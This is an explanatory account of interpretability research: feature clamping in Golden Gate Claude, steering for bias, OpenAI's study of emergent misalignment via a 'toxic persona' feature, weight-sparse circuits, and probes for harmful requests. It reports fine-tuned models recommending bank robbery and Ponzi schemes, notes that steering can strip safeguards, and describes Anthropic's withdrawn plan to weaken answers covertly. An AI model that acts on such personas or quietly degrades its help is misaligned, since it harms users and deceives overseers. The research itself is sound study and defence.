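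Users quickly published their own examples. The software developer Simon Willison called the model "absurdly fun and weird" in his blog post *Golden Gate Claude*. It had suggested "Golden Gate" as a name for a pet pelican because of the bird's "beautiful suspension cables", and its recipe for chocolate pretzels included wiping away the fog. Another user, riceissa (2024), challenged it in *golden gate claude, round 1* to give ten replies without mentioning San Francisco or the bridge. It agreed but failed every round. When riceissa asked about its obsession, it denied being obsessed and described the bridge again.

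### How clamping works

To steer the model, Templeton and colleagues rebuilt each activation x from its features, but with the strength of one feature set to a fixed value k. They then added back the original reconstruction error and let the later layers of the model carry on from the result. Everything except the chosen feature cancels out, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (k − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the feature's original strength and dᵢ is its direction, scaled to length 1. Researchers call this clamping because the feature contributes the same amount whatever the text is about. The team did it at every token, including those of the user's question.

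In the two-neuron layer from the earlier sections, suppose the place-name feature, with direction (1, 0), has never been stronger than 1 in ordinary text, and a researcher clamps it to 10.

| | Sarcasm only | Place name and sarcasm |
|---|---|---|
| Activation x | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.87) |
| Original strength of the place name | 0 | 0.5 |
| Rebuilt activation x̂ | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0.25, 0.43) |
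| Error | (0, 0) | (0.25, 0.44) |
| Rebuilt activation with the place name at 10 | (9.5, 0.87) | (9.75, 0.43) |
| New activation x′ | (9.5, 0.87) | (10, 0.87) |

In the text without a place name, the clamp adds 10 to the first neuron. In the other text it adds 9.5, because the feature was already at 0.5. The rest of the network now receives a very strong place-name signal for both texts. As in the earlier steering example, the clamp also changes the sarcasm reading, which falls from 1 to about −4 in the first text.

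In the paper, Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed strength in the dictionary's training data. Anthropic didn't publish the setting for the public version. The team usually had to clamp features beyond their normal range to get interesting behavior, and suspected this was because related features normally rise together, while a clamp raises only one. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token endlessly.

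Anthropic's announcement called clamping "a precise, surgical change" and contrasted it with two familiar ways of changing a chatbot's behavior. One is a system prompt, hidden text placed before the conversation that the model processes like any other text. The other is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights through further training. Clamping adds no text and leaves the weights unchanged, so removing the clamp immediately restores the original model.

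Visitors could not verify that description, because the website displayed neither the activations nor the setting, and a hidden prompt telling an ordinary chatbot to mention the bridge in every answer would produce many of the same replies. The model's denials in riceissa's conversation are weak evidence that it had no such prompt, since chatbots can deny following a prompt they have.

### What the demonstration established

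If Anthropic described the mechanism correctly, the demonstration gave good evidence that the feature has a causal effect, much as the paper's test of the code-error feature had. Visitors to the public version chose the questions, which reduced the usual worry about hand-picked examples.

Golden Gate Claude was weaker evidence about what the bridge feature does at ordinary strengths, because it only ever ran with the feature turned up. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Anthropic's own ratings classed the median text on which the feature was active as "irrelevant" to the bridge. The critic compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases. Templeton and colleagues had a partial answer, because the strongest activations affect behavior most and those matched the label well. They also suggested that a weak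 activation might express low confidence or a related idea, such as another San Francisco landmark.

The demonstration also gave visitors no way to compare the dictionary with simpler methods. A researcher can make a steering direction without a dictionary by subtracting one average activation from another, as in the sarcasm probe described earlier. In an appendix, Templeton and colleagues tried this in seven cases. The simple direction worked about as well as the feature in two and failed in the other five, including secrecy, flattery and code errors. But they had chosen these cases because steering with the feature worked, and they built each simple direction from only one or two examples. They acknowledged that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

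One working feature is also far from a complete account of the model. Anthropic stated in its summary for general readers that finding all the features with the same method would take more computing power than training Claude did. The demonstration had even less to do with safety. Steering can remove a safeguard as well as add one, as the scam feature had shown, and Anthropic claimed only that further research could make models safer.

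### The bias study

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering on a practical problem, using the same model and the largest of its three dictionaries. The researchers picked 29 features related to social bias and politics, such as age stereotypes, political neutrality and opposition to abortion. They steered each to nine levels between −20 and 20 and gave the model multiple-choice tests. Two tests measured general and medical knowledge. A third, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), measured nine kinds of social bias, and another set of questions covered opinions on abortion and immigration.

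Steering between −5 and 5 changed the model's answers without much loss of knowledge. Beyond that range accuracy fell sharply, and the researchers were surprised that the limits were the same for all 29 features. In an example from the study's appendix, the model completes a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, some of its completions used "she" and others "he". With the feature for awareness of gender bias at 5, it wrote "she" and added a comment on how many nurses are women. At 12, it rambled about women in elementary teaching instead of the nurse.

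The study refers readers to the original paper for details of the method. If the study and the paper use the same units, Golden Gate Claude at ten times the maximum would have been well outside the usable range. That is fine for a demonstration of cause and effect, which needs an obvious change, but a company that wanted to sell a slightly less biased model would need a subtle change that left everything else unchanged.

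Within the usable range, some features changed the model's answers in the way their labels suggested. Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. The neutrality and multiple-perspectives features both reduced bias scores in all nine BBQ categories. The multiple-perspectives feature did so without lowering accuracy on the test, and setting it to 5 cut the age bias score by 17%.

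Other features had effects that could not be predicted from their labels. Turning up the feature for gender bias awareness, which a developer might do to reduce bias, increased the gender bias score by 10%. It also increased the age bias score by 13%, although the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age. The anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration by 21.6 points, more than five times as much as the immigration feature did.

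Anthropic concluded that the method cannot guarantee that a feature's effect on the output will match its label, because researchers label features by the text that activates them. The bridge was an easy case because reading about a bridge and talking about one involve the same subject. But a model that strongly represents discrimination, for example, could avoid it, discuss it or engage in it.

Durmus and colleagues (2024) also compared steering with ordinary prompts in *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They told the model to hold various views on abortion, then asked it about both abortion and immigration. The table shows their results for two of those prompts alongside the steering results.

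| | Change in anti-abortion answers | Change in anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 | 50 points | 21.6 points |
| Switching the prompt from generally for abortion rights to generally against abortion | 70 points | 35 points |

Prompting had a larger effect than steering on both subjects. The unintended effect was about 43% as large as the intended one for steering and 50% for prompting, a small difference given that the researchers estimated answers from only ten samples per question. Anthropic called the comparison preliminary and said it was unclear which method was better. Still, the results weaken the case for calling steering "surgical". Clamping changes precisely chosen numbers inside the model, but its effects on behavior spread about as widely as those of a paragraph of instructions.

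The study also covered only 29 features out of millions, and its multiple-choice results may not predict behavior well in long conversations. The researchers steered the question's tokens as well as the response, which may have changed how the model understood the question. They suggested steering only the response, or changing a feature only when another one is active, but didn't test either approach.

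Outside researchers found similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used features to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests. The steered model also refused more harmless requests, and it scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning, even though it refused none of the test questions. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examine Anthropic's claim that it can understand and control models through features. The title gives an example of a misleading feature label.

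### Communication or advertising

Golden Gate Claude worked well as science communication. Few people will read a long paper on dictionary learning, but anyone could ask the model for a pretzel recipe and see what a feature does. The website warned under every reply not to expect "reasonable" responses, so visitors were unlikely to mistake the altered model for the normal one. Many visitors ran their own experiments. UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* describes one in which a researcher presented the model's replies to another Claude model as an interview with a dementia patient and asked for a diagnosis. The second model suggested frontotemporal dementia, partly because the "patient" kept returning to the same subject.

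The demonstration was also good publicity, and Anthropic was addressing customers, recruits and policymakers at the same time. It ran inside the Claude product, where users clicked a bridge icon. Anthropic's site files the announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, under "Product", but that label proves little by itself because the announcement also appears at a research address on the site. The summary for general readers is better evidence, because it praises Claude's "best-in-industry safety profile" in the middle of an account of the science and ends with job openings on the team. The paper's acknowledgments thank the communications team for help with publicity and the policy team for help with a two-page memo.

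Anthropic also had some interest in selling steering. In an undated sign-up form, it offered developers a trial of its Beta Steering API, a service for adjusting some of Claude's features from their own programs. The company's commercial terms applied, and it asked testers for feedback on the design and encouraged them to tag Anthropic when they shared what they built. It banned steering in anything customers would use and reserved the right to end access at any time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* described the offer as a new way to customize language models. The bias study explains why a company might hesitate to turn the trial into a product. Developers already had prompts, which were easier to use and seemed about as precise.

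The Golden Gate Bridge feature suited both purposes. The bridge is a harmless and funny subject, and visitors could tell at once whether the model was talking about it. A feature for honesty or deception would have been more relevant to safety, but visitors could not have judged its effect unless they already knew which answers were true, and a deceptive Claude would have been poor advertising. Anthropic could have communicated the finding just as well on a separate research page. Putting the model in its main product brought in more visitors and tied the finding to the brand, so commercial motives probably influenced where the demonstration appeared more than what it showed.

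Some press coverage claimed more than the evidence supported. Hard Fork's *Google Eats Rocks + A Win for A.I. Interpretability + Safety Vibe Check* (2024), a podcast episode with Anthropic's Joshua Batson, called the experiment "a major breakthrough" in understanding how language models work. The advance was in the paper, which showed that dictionary learning could work on a large commercial model, and Golden Gate Claude made one of the paper's results easy to see.

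### Who controls the dial

The UCSF researcher enjoyed the demonstration but was alarmed that someone could steer a chatbot to favor a particular politician and users would have no easy way to notice. The post adds that big companies with their own interests design these models. Anthropic had already partly answered this concern in its summary, explaining that users couldn't manipulate features themselves and that anyone with a model's weights could remove its safeguards by much simpler methods. This addresses misuse by outsiders, but not the possibility of a company secretly steering its own model.

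In June 2026, Anthropic announced a safeguard that could have worked in that way. The system card for Claude Fable 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, described limits on help with building frontier language models. According to the passage Willison (2026) quotes, the safeguards would reduce Claude's effectiveness "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Claude would still answer, and users would not see the safeguards. For dangerous requests about biology or cybersecurity, by contrast, Fable openly handed the conversation to a weaker model.

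Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected the hidden limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a user asks or make clear that it won't. Within days, Anthropic promised to make the safeguards visible and apologized for "the wrong tradeoff" in a statement to WIRED, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version described the original safeguards.

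The episode shows that the UCSF researcher's concern was realistic, but not that Anthropic used dictionary features to weaken Fable's answers. The system card listed steering as one of several possible methods, and a steering vector need not come from a sparse autoencoder. Visitors to Golden Gate Claude knew they were talking to an altered model, while Fable's users would have had to guess. The public learned of the plan from the system card, since people who only received slightly worse answers would have had little reason to suspect it.

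### What other formats let outsiders check

Anthropic presented its March 2025 tracing papers with explanatory videos and press briefings. A video can show the steps from Dallas to Austin more clearly than a steered chatbot could, because the viewer sees parts of the computation as well as the answer. But the viewer sees only examples the company chose, which matters because the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. A journalist at a briefing can ask about the failures or call an outside expert, though neither the journalist nor the expert can inspect Claude's internals.

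The tracing tools that Anthropic released two months later allow a better test. On Neuronpedia, a visitor can enter a new sentence, generate its graph, change a feature and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Neuronpedia uses open models, however, so a successful test supports the method but does not confirm any particular claim about Claude. By contrast, visitors to Golden Gate Claude used Anthropic's commercial model but saw none of its internals.

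The interactive demonstrations of the 2026 methods for turning activations into words let visitors enter their own text and read an explanation of the model's activations on it. A fluent explanation can be wrong, so a trial is useful when the visitor already knows something the explanation should contain, or can predict how editing the text should change the explanation.

Google DeepMind's closest counterpart is Gemma Scope, a 2024 collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. On Neuronpedia, visitors can choose a feature and how strongly to steer the model with it, so they can look for the strength at which steering stops being useful and starts to damage the answers. OpenAI published online viewers with its work on neurons and sparse autoencoders, where readers can compare a proposed label with the text that activates the neuron or feature. This lets them check the label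 but not the causal effect, which Golden Gate Claude made easy to see. Neither Google DeepMind nor OpenAI appears to have let the public talk to a steered version of its commercial chatbot. Anthropic's trial for developers offered more control over a commercial model than any of these, but only to accepted applicants and only for features Anthropic selected.

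## OpenAI's program, from neuron explanations to sparse circuits

OpenAI's interpretability researchers have twice changed what they try to explain. In 2023 they studied single neurons, and in 2024 they studied the features of a sparse autoencoder. By late 2025 they were training new models whose individual connections a person could understand.

### From neurons to GPT-4's features

In the 2023 project, one language model explained another's neurons, but only a small share of them were found to be interpretable. In June 2024 OpenAI published a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4. According to an overview of the field by DeepScience, the autoencoder has 16 million features and is k-sparse, which means that it keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. Fixing the number of active features in advance removes the need for a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the feature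 activations.

Two of the paper's authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI by the time it came out. They had led the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power in 2023. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after they left, The Next Web reports, and Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He joined Anthropic the same month, according to The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*.

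Researchers from the earlier projects led the later work. Leo Gao and Tom Dupré la Tour, who had both worked on the GPT-4 paper, each helped lead one of the two large studies of 2025. Dan Mossing, who had worked on the neuron explanations, co-wrote both studies.

### Bad car advice and bank robbery

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) investigated a result that Betley and colleagues had published earlier that year. After further training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

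The OpenAI team first checked how general the effect was. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and gave each question correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They trained separate copies of GPT-4o on these sets and tested every copy on the same 44 questions. A grading model counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

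Training on any of the sets of wrong answers produced the effect, and training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obvious ones, though they are harder to spot when checking training data by eye. The effect also appeared in o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the team rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it could hardly have taught the model an entire malicious character. Wang and colleagues suspected that the training drew on something already in the model. Some of these models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

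### The toxic persona feature

To find what had changed inside the model, the team compared its features before and after the bad training, a procedure they call model diffing:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training.
2. They ran the 44 questions through the original model and the misaligned copies, and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen.
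3. They steered the original model with each of 1,000 candidates, then adjusted the strength for the most promising ones so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.
4. They kept the ten features that produced the most misbehavior and examined the texts on which each was most active.

The team used the 2023 project's automated explanation method, with a newer model, to help label the features.

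The feature ranked tenth had the strongest effect. It is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, and also on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the toxic persona. Most of the other nine involve sarcasm or fiction, and one is active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned copies reduced their misbehavior. The subtraction is better evidence than Golden Gate Claude because it reduced behavior that training had produced, whereas only steering had created the bridge obsession.

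The team's explanation is that a model trained on a large body of human text learns to write as many kinds of character, including villains. Training it on bad health advice strengthens whatever makes that advice more likely, and strengthening a villain character has that effect immediately. The model then also answers as a villain would on other subjects, such as banks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this account is incomplete. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm feature did produce errors. Each set of bad data led to its own mixture of misbehavior, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features that the bad training had weakened most. Strengthening some of them also repaired the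 misaligned copies, so the toxic persona is one of several things the training changes.

Outside researchers have since found much the same in open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. By steering single features, they made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned ones back nearly to normal. They also searched a million web documents for the likely source of the features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes extracting the persona directions before any bad training, with random directions as a control. Both results support OpenAI's guess that the bad training amplifies something the model already has.

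### Repair and early warning

To repair the copy trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, almost none of its answers to the 44 questions were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, however, some kinds of misbehavior had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

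Using good data to correct the effects of bad data doesn't require a sparse autoencoder. A team that had never looked inside the model could have tried it and would have seen the same improvement. The interpretability work helped explain the problem, and its practical promise is in detecting it.

To test detection, the team trained copies of the model on mixtures of good and bad answers. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the data was bad for health advice, and 75% for code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the behavioral test still gave a score of zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which also scored zero. Such an early warning could be very useful to a company that trains models continually or lets customers fine-tune them on data it has not checked.

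However, the team had chosen the feature using examples of the misbehavior it was meant to predict. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature and three sarcastic features still ranked among the top 100, but a person would have to notice them on the list and suspect a problem. The researchers describe their case as relatively straightforward for an auditor because they knew what was wrong, could provoke it easily, and were comparing the same model before and after a short, narrow course of training. They thought better of sparse autoencoders after this work, since the method had led them to an answer faster than simpler ways of finding directions.

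*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, December 2025) continued this work with a method for tracing a misaligned answer to particular features.

### Training a model to be readable

The dictionary methods described so far translate a trained model's activations into a readable form. This translation can introduce errors, as the error nodes in Anthropic's graphs showed. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this step by training models that are simpler from the start.

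In an ordinary, or dense, network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues limited each neuron to a few dozen connections by setting most weights to zero. After every training step, their method keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two out of five, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.05, 0.4, −1.2 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0, 0, −1.2 and 0. Training starts with all the weights in use and gradually reduces the number, until about one in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. The models are small, and the team trained them only on Python code.

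Even a sparse model has many parts that are irrelevant to a given task. The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code, and isolated the parts that each task requires by pruning. Every node, such as a neuron or one number in an attention layer, gets a switch mᵢ that is either 1 or 0:

xᵢ′ = mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

With the switch at 1, the node keeps its normal activation xᵢ. With the switch at 0, it is stuck at x̄ᵢ, its average over ordinary text, and so carries no information about the case at hand. A second round of training leaves the weights alone and looks for the switch settings that minimize

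task loss + c × (number of nodes left on)

The constant c is the penalty for each node kept. If c is 0.001, a node is removed when its removal raises the task loss by only 0.0005. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### How a small model closes a quotation mark

In Python, quoted text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The pruned circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections and works in two steps.

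First, two neurons in an early layer process each token. One is positive on an opening quotation mark, single or double, so it detects quotes. The other is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it classifies them. A later attention layer then selects which earlier token to copy from. It multiplies a number from the current token (the query) by a number from each earlier token (the key) and gives the most weight to the token with the largest product. The detector supplies the key, and the classifier supplies the value, which is the information the layer copies.

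In an example with invented numbers, the code so far is `print("hello`, the query is 5, and the two neurons give 1, −1 or 0. Gao and colleagues describe the mechanism itself.

| Token | Detector (key) | Query × key | Share of attention | Classifier (value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| print | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |
| (" | 1 | 5 | 98.7% | 1 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0 |

The layer weights each value by its share and adds them up to get 0.99, which favors a double mark. If the text had opened with a single mark, the classifier would have given −1 and the result would have been −0.99.

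The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but its performance collapsed when they removed only the circuit. The two neurons, the key and the value have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them.

The researchers put their explanation of a bracket-closing circuit to a more demanding test. A Python list inside another list must end with two closing brackets, so the model has to track how deeply the list is nested. It does this by averaging an open-bracket detector over all the text so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, so the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists. It did, even with all its parts switched on, and dense models of similar ability, which had not been made sparse, failed in the same way. This supports the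 explanation, because a wrong one would be unlikely to predict correctly how the model handles new inputs.

The team worked through three tasks in this way, spending about a working day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, but even so, the nesting circuit was much more entangled with the rest of its network than the quotation circuit was.

### What readability costs

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Comparing equally capable models matters because a less capable model might have smaller circuits simply by doing less.

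At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the model worse. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights performs better and has smaller circuits, since training can choose from more possible connections. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability, partly because much of the computation is multiplication by zero. The researchers conclude that it will be "infeasible" to train readable frontier models this way or to interpret existing ones fully.

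Gao and colleagues tried to get around this problem by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translators they call bridges between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's quote classifier from double to single and passed the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important subjects such as deception, though the results on quotation marks may not carry over to such a different subject.

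### Does the pruned circuit belong to the model?

Pruning searches many possible subnetworks for one that does the task, so it may find one that the full model never uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this during Anthropic's fellowship program on small models he trained on children's stories. He confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits that look readable. He then invented a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time, although a well-trained model would not have learned that rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed a circuit of about 10 nodes.

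In other cases a node's role changed, as with one that marked questions in the pruned model but not in the full one. Drori also pruned a model on sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had opposite genders. The full model could handle sentences in which both had the same gender, but many of the pruned circuits could not. They had apparently learned to pick the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender, a shortcut that works only on the examples used for pruning.

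Drori blames the pruning and leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. His models had only two layers, and he replaced the values of pruned nodes with zero, whereas OpenAI used their averages. He later thought this might have made his circuits less faithful. Still, his results mean that a small circuit with a good score is not enough to show that the circuit is faithful to the model. The bracket prediction is better supported than the circuit sizes because Gao and colleagues tested it on the whole model.

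### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied single weights in the sparse model OpenAI had released, without pruning it. To find the text on which a weight matters, they set it to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places.

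A rule passed if restoring the deleted weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the increase in the model's average loss, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. For example, if deleting the weight raised the loss by 0.0004, restoring it where the rule applied had to lower the loss by at least 0.0003. Rules that covered more than half of all the text did not count. One successful rule applied to the words "import" and "from", which Python uses to load other code. Restoring the weight only on those words undid essentially the whole increase.

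| Model | Weights whose rule passed on one new sample | Passed reliably across ten |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, on code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, on stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, on stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract of the conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which matches the results of the looser test. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, because they share an architecture and a body of text. In that comparison, sparsity raises the stricter figure about sixfold. The percentages also vary by up to 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking stays the same.

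These figures exclude weights that are zero. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of a sparse model's weights have an explanation if the zeros are included. This is true, but a zero weight is a missing connection and doesn't need an explanation. A rule also identifies when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does. In the most readable model, 85% of the working weights have no reliable rule, though some may depend on meanings that such rules cannot express.

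### Why OpenAI paid for it

In its announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and says that mechanistic interpretability has so far been less immediately useful than reading the reasoning that models write out. In a post with the same title as the paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao wrote that the method would probably never be used to train frontier models directly. He hopes eventually to produce a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020). He thinks such a model could help greatly in developing a general theory of cognition.

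The sparse models are therefore built to be studied. Gao, who has also publicly defended ambitious interpretability, wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train special models is "a downside of our approach", which he accepts because the resulting circuits are clean. If networks of all kinds solve similar problems in similar ways, researchers can use a mechanism found in a cheap small model to decide what to look for in an expensive large one. The bracket mistake is some evidence for this, but one mistake in small models does not show that it holds in frontier models.

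The project also costs less than the thousandfold penalty suggests, since the penalty applies to models that were tiny to start with, and the paper has six authors. A company of OpenAI's size can afford that for a small chance of a large advance, and it gets a respected paper and some goodwill from researchers in the meantime. Reputation may well have helped the project, but it can't explain the choice of method, because a steered chatbot would have attracted more attention for less work. Neither the announcement nor Gao's post sets a deadline for the readable GPT-3.

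Whether OpenAI will keep funding interpretability is less clear. *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026), a Financial Times report, cites ten current and former employees as saying that the company had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research (TechBriefly, 2026). Neither account mentions cuts to interpretability specifically.

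### Publications and departures in 2026

The sparse-circuits paper, based on research from 2025, appeared in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. It is OpenAI's most visible interpretability publication of the year, apart from the company's work on probes for monitoring. Researchers outside OpenAI did the main follow-up studies on sparse models.

Several authors have left OpenAI. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety and a co-author of the persona paper, has left, according to The Next Web. Jacob Coxon, a co-author of the sparse-circuits paper, left for Anthropic earlier in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, after four months there, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He had worked mainly on pretraining at both companies, the first and largest stage of building a model, so his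 departure was a smaller loss to OpenAI's interpretability team than the headlines might suggest. One of Drori's two mentors in Anthropic's fellowship program was Jeff Wu, who has the same name as the last author of OpenAI's GPT-4 autoencoder paper.

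## Google DeepMind's tests of sparse autoencoders and its change of method

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had scaled up to Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers usually compared two autoencoders by how accurately each reconstructed a model's activations with the same number of active features. The team found designs that scored better, but could not tell what practical benefit a better score brought. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024. The team then looked for a task that would be useful to people with no interest in features, and compared the autoencoders with the simplest tool that could do it.

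### Detecting harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The task was to detect harmful user requests from a model's activations. A detector has to keep working when people phrase requests in unexpected ways, and the team thought sparse autoencoders would have an advantage there. A plain linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it can pick up accidental differences between its harmful and harmless examples. A probe limited to a few interpretable SAE features should be less likely to do so.

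The researchers used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models. They took harmful requests from one public collection and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, such as an instruction to play a role, to some of the harmful requests. They also put some harmful text inside innocent tasks, such as asking the model only to count the words in it. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 1,014 more of the same kinds. They also tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar examples, with requests from other sources, two new jailbreaks and two new innocent tasks.

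The linear probe computes a score from the whole activation x:

score = w · x + b

The sparse probe uses only k features from the dictionary, with strengths f₁ to fₖ:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ + b

One way to choose the k features is to take those whose average strength differs most between harmful and harmless examples. In this illustration with invented numbers, k is 2.

| Feature | Average on harmful requests | Average on harmless requests | Difference |
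|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Question mark | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Cooking | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |

The probe keeps two features, one for violence and one for the question mark. Suppose its score is the strength of the violence feature minus the strength of the question-mark feature, and any score above zero is classified as harmful. A violent request phrased as a question, with strengths of 1.2 for violence and 2 for the question mark, would score −0.8 and be classified as harmless.

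Smith and colleagues ran into this problem. A question-mark feature was among the best at separating their two collections, because only the harmless one contained questions. They noticed the mistake because the feature was interpretable, and removed such formatting differences before the main comparison.

### What the probes scored

The team measured each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

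| Probe | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Sparse probe with one feature | Much worse, even on its own training examples | Below the linear probe |
| Sparse probe with about 20 features | Nearly perfect | Below the linear probe, by a small margin |

The linear probe put about one pair in a thousand in the wrong order on data unlike its training data. The sparse probes did worse than the linear probe on this kind of data, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the dictionaries further on chat conversations closed about half the gap.

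Another experiment suggested one reason. The researchers compared linear probes trained on the original activations with probes trained on activations that the dictionary had rebuilt. With the team's published dictionaries for Gemma, rebuilding lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar data and 0.048 on unfamiliar data. With a loss of 0.048, a probe that would otherwise misorder one pair in a thousand misorders about 49. The dictionary had therefore lost some information about harmful intent, and a test on familiar data alone would hardly have shown it.

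The comparison was not entirely fair to the dictionaries. They had revealed the question-mark mistake, and the linear probe benefited from the cleaner data. The probe also scored 0.999, which left almost no room for improvement, so this task could reveal a weakness in the dictionaries but hardly a strength. However, Smith and colleagues had said beforehand that the dictionaries could do well without beating the probe, if they came close to its score while working in a noticeably different way.

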